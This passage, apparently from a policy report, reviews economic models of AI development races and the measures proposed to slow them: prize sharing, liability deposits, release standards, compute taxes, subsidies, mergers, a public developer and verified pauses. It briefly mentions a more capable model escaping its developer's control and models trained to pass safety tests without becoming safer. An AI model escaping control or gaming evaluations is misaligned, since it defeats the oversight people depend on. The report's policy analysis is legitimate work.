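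Developers in this model are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. With two evenly matched firms and moderate enmity, both gain by pledging the whole prize, provided they consider giving it away no more than 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway can only lose by signing. The clause can be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed, which avoids disadvantaging early signatories but lets a single holdout block it.

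The report also finds that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning who was ahead. That is reassuring about the period before anyone wins, but once A has won, the danger has passed and A can gain by keeping all 100. The winner may even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A windfall clause is therefore least reliable when the prize is a decisive capability, which is when sharing matters most. Handing over shares in the company before the race ends would be harder to undo than a promise of future profits.

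Open publication also shrinks the prize. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's technology. In Gan's model, this slows laboratories to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave much out, which restores part of the head start, and foreign rivals can also read what they release. Choi and colleagues recommend a milder version, public support for open models and for academic access to computing power and data. They expect it to reduce first-mover advantages and encourage more varied technology, which would make a rush less likely.

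### Making the leader pay for a disaster

A penalty that only the leader pays raises Tan's preemption threshold, whereas the loss from a shared disaster cancels out of it. In a winner-take-all race, a penalty of P for causing a disaster raises the threshold to (I + (1 − π)P)/π. This equals the joint threshold when P is 2D, the two developers' combined loss. Tan's formulas for the same example show that any increase in the follower's share reduces the penalty needed to reach the joint threshold.

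| Follower's share of the prize | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 1,000 |
| **9% (prizes of 100 and 10)** | 782 |
| **25%** | 400 |
| **42%** | 0 |

Nobody can collect a penalty after an extinction, so Tan proposes making the developer deposit the money before launch, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that launches without an independent safety certificate forfeits the deposit, whether or not a disaster follows. Because this loss is certain, the deposit can be smaller than Tan's rule suggests. A certain loss of 200 deters a developer as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000. But the deposit doesn't deter a certified launch, so it works only as well as the certifier can recognise danger.

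Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers liability most effective for disasters that people survive. Tan adds that a developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty for survivable failures should also discourage unsurvivable ones. This is plausible where the same precautions prevent both, but weaker where the precautions differ. For example, a company can stop its model from leaking customers' data without learning whether a more capable model would escape its control.

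A company can lose no more than its assets, so liability stops adding to its losses at levels of harm far below extinction. If A has assets of 50, a penalty of 1,000 costs it at most 50, and a 20 percent risk of that penalty costs it only 10 on average. Compulsory insurance could provide the rest of the money, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a company's drive to survive may matter more than its inability to pay. If A expects to fail unless it comes first, the threat of bankruptcy does little more to deter it.

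Choi and colleagues derive a different rule because they also count what customers gain. If a safe system is worth C to customers for every 1 it earns the firm, and a catastrophe costs society D, the firm's liability should be

L = D/(1 + C).

The firm should bear the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. Suppose a safe system earns the firm 100 and gives customers another 100, while an unsafe one costs society 100. The firm receives half the benefit, so it should pay half the harm, or 50. Making it pay the full 100 would discourage releases that were worth the risk.

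These are the numbers from the earlier example, in which two firms with very similar systems both rushed, although both would have done better to wait. The rule corrects a single firm's incentives but does not remove the advantage of a head start. Stopping the rush in that example would require a liability of just over 60 or a reduction in the early firm's later market share from 70 percent to below 58 percent. A regulator who expects a race therefore has to choose between a penalty that would be too high for a lone firm and a second measure that reduces the advantage of a head start.

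### Rules about release

A government can also forbid early releases directly. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) compares several ways of doing so in a preemption game and finds that a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome for society. In the release example, a standard requiring a 94 percent chance of working would keep A and B off the market until month 33 instead of month 8.3. Month 33 is when a developer without a rival would choose to release.

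A compulsory waiting period between announcement and release can backfire. Developers still compete to announce first, and if they must settle the product's design when they announce it, the wait adds nothing to its quality. A and B would announce after 8.3 months and release the same half-finished product later. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* finds that quality can even fall. A waiting period is more useful if developers must spend it on tests and may change the product in response.

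Enforcing a standard requires someone to measure what it demands. Reliability in ordinary use is easy to test, but the chance of a rare disaster is not, and a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. A standard for public releases also leaves a laboratory free to use a dangerous model in its own research. Taxes on unsafe releases do not need a fixed threshold, but by themselves they correct only part of the problem because the advantage of being first remains.

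### Computing prices and subsidies

A tax on computing power slows everyone, but not necessarily toward safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety grows with the power α of the computing devoted to it, performance grows with the power β, and θ again measures how much harder high performance makes safety. If a developer multiplies both budgets by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

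c^(α − θβ).

More expensive computing therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, so that safety responds less to computing power than performance does, the tax helps only when θ is above 0.6. Below that, developers cut safety work so much that the added risk outweighs the reduction in risk from lower performance.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy for one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, because that developer no longer has to fear its rivals and can spend freely on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives one reason, which is that a small subsidy can help a trailing developer catch up without giving it a safe lead. In their model, if B is 0.6 months behind A and each would lose 500 in a disaster, the risk is 60 percent.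 Moving B forward by 0.6 months makes the two level and raises the risk to 100 percent. Moving B forward by 4.6 months puts it four months ahead and eliminates the risk.

For the same reason, when safety greatly slows performance, a given subsidy usually does more good if it goes to the more productive developer. Subsidizing the more cautious developer reliably helps only if it is much more cautious than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer who is only somewhat more cautious often reduces safety. A government would therefore need to know a lot about each company, and be willing to give one of them an overwhelming advantage, for this policy to be better than doing nothing.

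### Fewer developers, or a careful public one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare because developers put less into speed when they have fewer rivals. In the earlier example of developers who divide their resources between speed and safety, the risk was 8.6 percent with three developers. It would be 7.8 percent if they merged into two and kept the same total resources, and 5.8 percent with a single developer.

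Extra resources lower the risk when there are few developers but raise it when there are many, so Dziuda told UChicago Harris that taxing or restricting resources is not always the answer. Governments might first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Providing support before limiting the number would speed up the race.

The benefits in this example are modest, and the example omits some costs of mergers. Customers lose the lower prices and variety that competition brings, and one company may end up with great power. The remaining developers may also rely on the same method and share its flaws.

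Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public developer that puts safety first. It offers a safer route to the technology and, they argue, encourages private firms to be more careful. Suppose a public project with ten times the resources of a private firm joins two private developers but puts only 5 percent of them into speed. It would win 39 percent of the time, and the overall risk would fall from 7.9 to about 5 percent. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the cases where the public project wins. The private firms hardly change their behaviour if losing to it is still worth 10 to each of them. If the project shared enough of its results to raise that to 30, they would cut their own risk from 7.9 to 7.5 percent.

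The plan fails if the public project joins the race. A government that mainly wants to beat another country has as much reason to cut back on safety as a company does, and it has more resources to move quickly.

### What an agreement must achieve

One careful developer can sometimes slow the others by example. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work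 in the long run.

A binding agreement has to make cheating unprofitable, so the parties must be able to detect it while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two rival countries could keep a pause under that condition. In its scenario, the leader starts six months ahead. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

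The two countries keep adding computing power during the pause, however, so the longer it lasts, the less time a secret restart would need to succeed. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. To have a 90 percent chance of discovering a restart within 12 months, inspectors need a detection rate of 0.19 a month. If they have only 6.9 months, they need 0.33. In Gan's example, the required rate reaches 0.33 after 18.9 months, at which point the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries.

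| Change to the agreement | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 months |
| **Both sides do verified safety research** | 25.5 months |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It cannot begin |

These dates depend on assumed payoffs for each country, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact months. Still, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China, would need much better terms than any in the table. Since growing computing power shortens the available time, limiting new chips during the pause looks at least as important as adding inspectors.

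Deterrence also requires a credible response to violations once they are detected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves open what that response would have to be. In Gan's model, the other country restarts its own programme because regaining its position is worth the extra danger. If the danger were great enough to make restarting unattractive, a country could cheat without fearing this response, although cheating would also be less tempting. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, so the countries still need enough trust to begin cooperating.

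Tan also points out that verification can backfire near the end of a race. It reassures a leader who can see that its rival is far behind, but a follower who sees that the leader is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser, so that the follower has a reason to wait.

### The case against intervening

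Every effective measure postpones benefits as well as dangers. Gan's common rule delays the most advanced systems by more than four years, and the calculation leaves out what customers and patients lose from the delay. If the delay were capped at 12 months, the rule would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Ignoring discounting, that is worthwhile if a catastrophe would harm the public more than losing about 43 months of the postponed benefits. If the same delay cut the risk by only one percentage point, the catastrophe would have to be worse than losing 100 years of them. People who think the danger is small can therefore oppose a slowdown without undervaluing safety.

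Delay can add to the danger. In Gan's model, a slower race is safer because researchers learn about safety in the extra time. If they learned nothing, the world would be exposed to its existing systems for longer.

Many of these measures also protect established companies. A large developer may easily afford a deposit of 200 that a newcomer cannot pay, and companies that help write a standard can shape it to suit themselves. A government cannot easily avoid this effect, because the barriers that reduce the pressure to race also shield established companies from competition. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

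The hardest objection is that the rules do not bind foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines two domestic rules, a ceiling on monthly risk and a lag on the models that laboratories may use in their own research. Both make the leading country's programme safer but raise the risk to the world if a foreign follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, so the follower can catch up when its systems are very capable but less safe. This is an argument against those particular rules more than against restraint in general. A government could slow its companies earlier, or make the leader's methods harder to copy, so that a follower would need longer to catch up.

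The table matches each measure to the quantity it changes.

| Measure | Quantity it changes | Condition for success | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windfall clause or other prize sharing** | Gap between first and second prize | The winner cannot refuse to pay | A decisive winner keeps everything, or an equal split makes everyone wait |
| **Open publication** | Length of a lead | Everyone publishes fully and at once | Private research continues, and outsiders copy the results |
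| **Liability or a deposit** | The leader's own cost of an unsafe launch | The developer can pay, and certifiers can recognise danger | Bankruptcy, or a disaster nobody survives |
| **Minimum release standard** | Earliest release date | Regulators can measure the danger | Developers train for the test or use unsafe models internally |
| **Compulsory waiting period** | Time between announcement and release | Developers use the time to improve the product | They announce earlier, with the design already fixed |
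| **Dearer computing power** | Amount spent on speed and safety | Performance outpaces safety as spending grows | Developers cut safety work more than speed |
| **Subsidy for one developer** | Size of the lead | The subsidy puts rivals far behind | A small subsidy makes the race closer |
| **Mergers** | Number of developers | The merged firms face no close outside rival | Higher prices and concentrated power |
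| **Cautious public developer** | Chance that a careful project wins | It stays cautious when it falls behind | It joins the race |
| **Verified pause** | What each side gains by continuing alone | Detection leaves time for a credible response | Growing computing power shortens that time |
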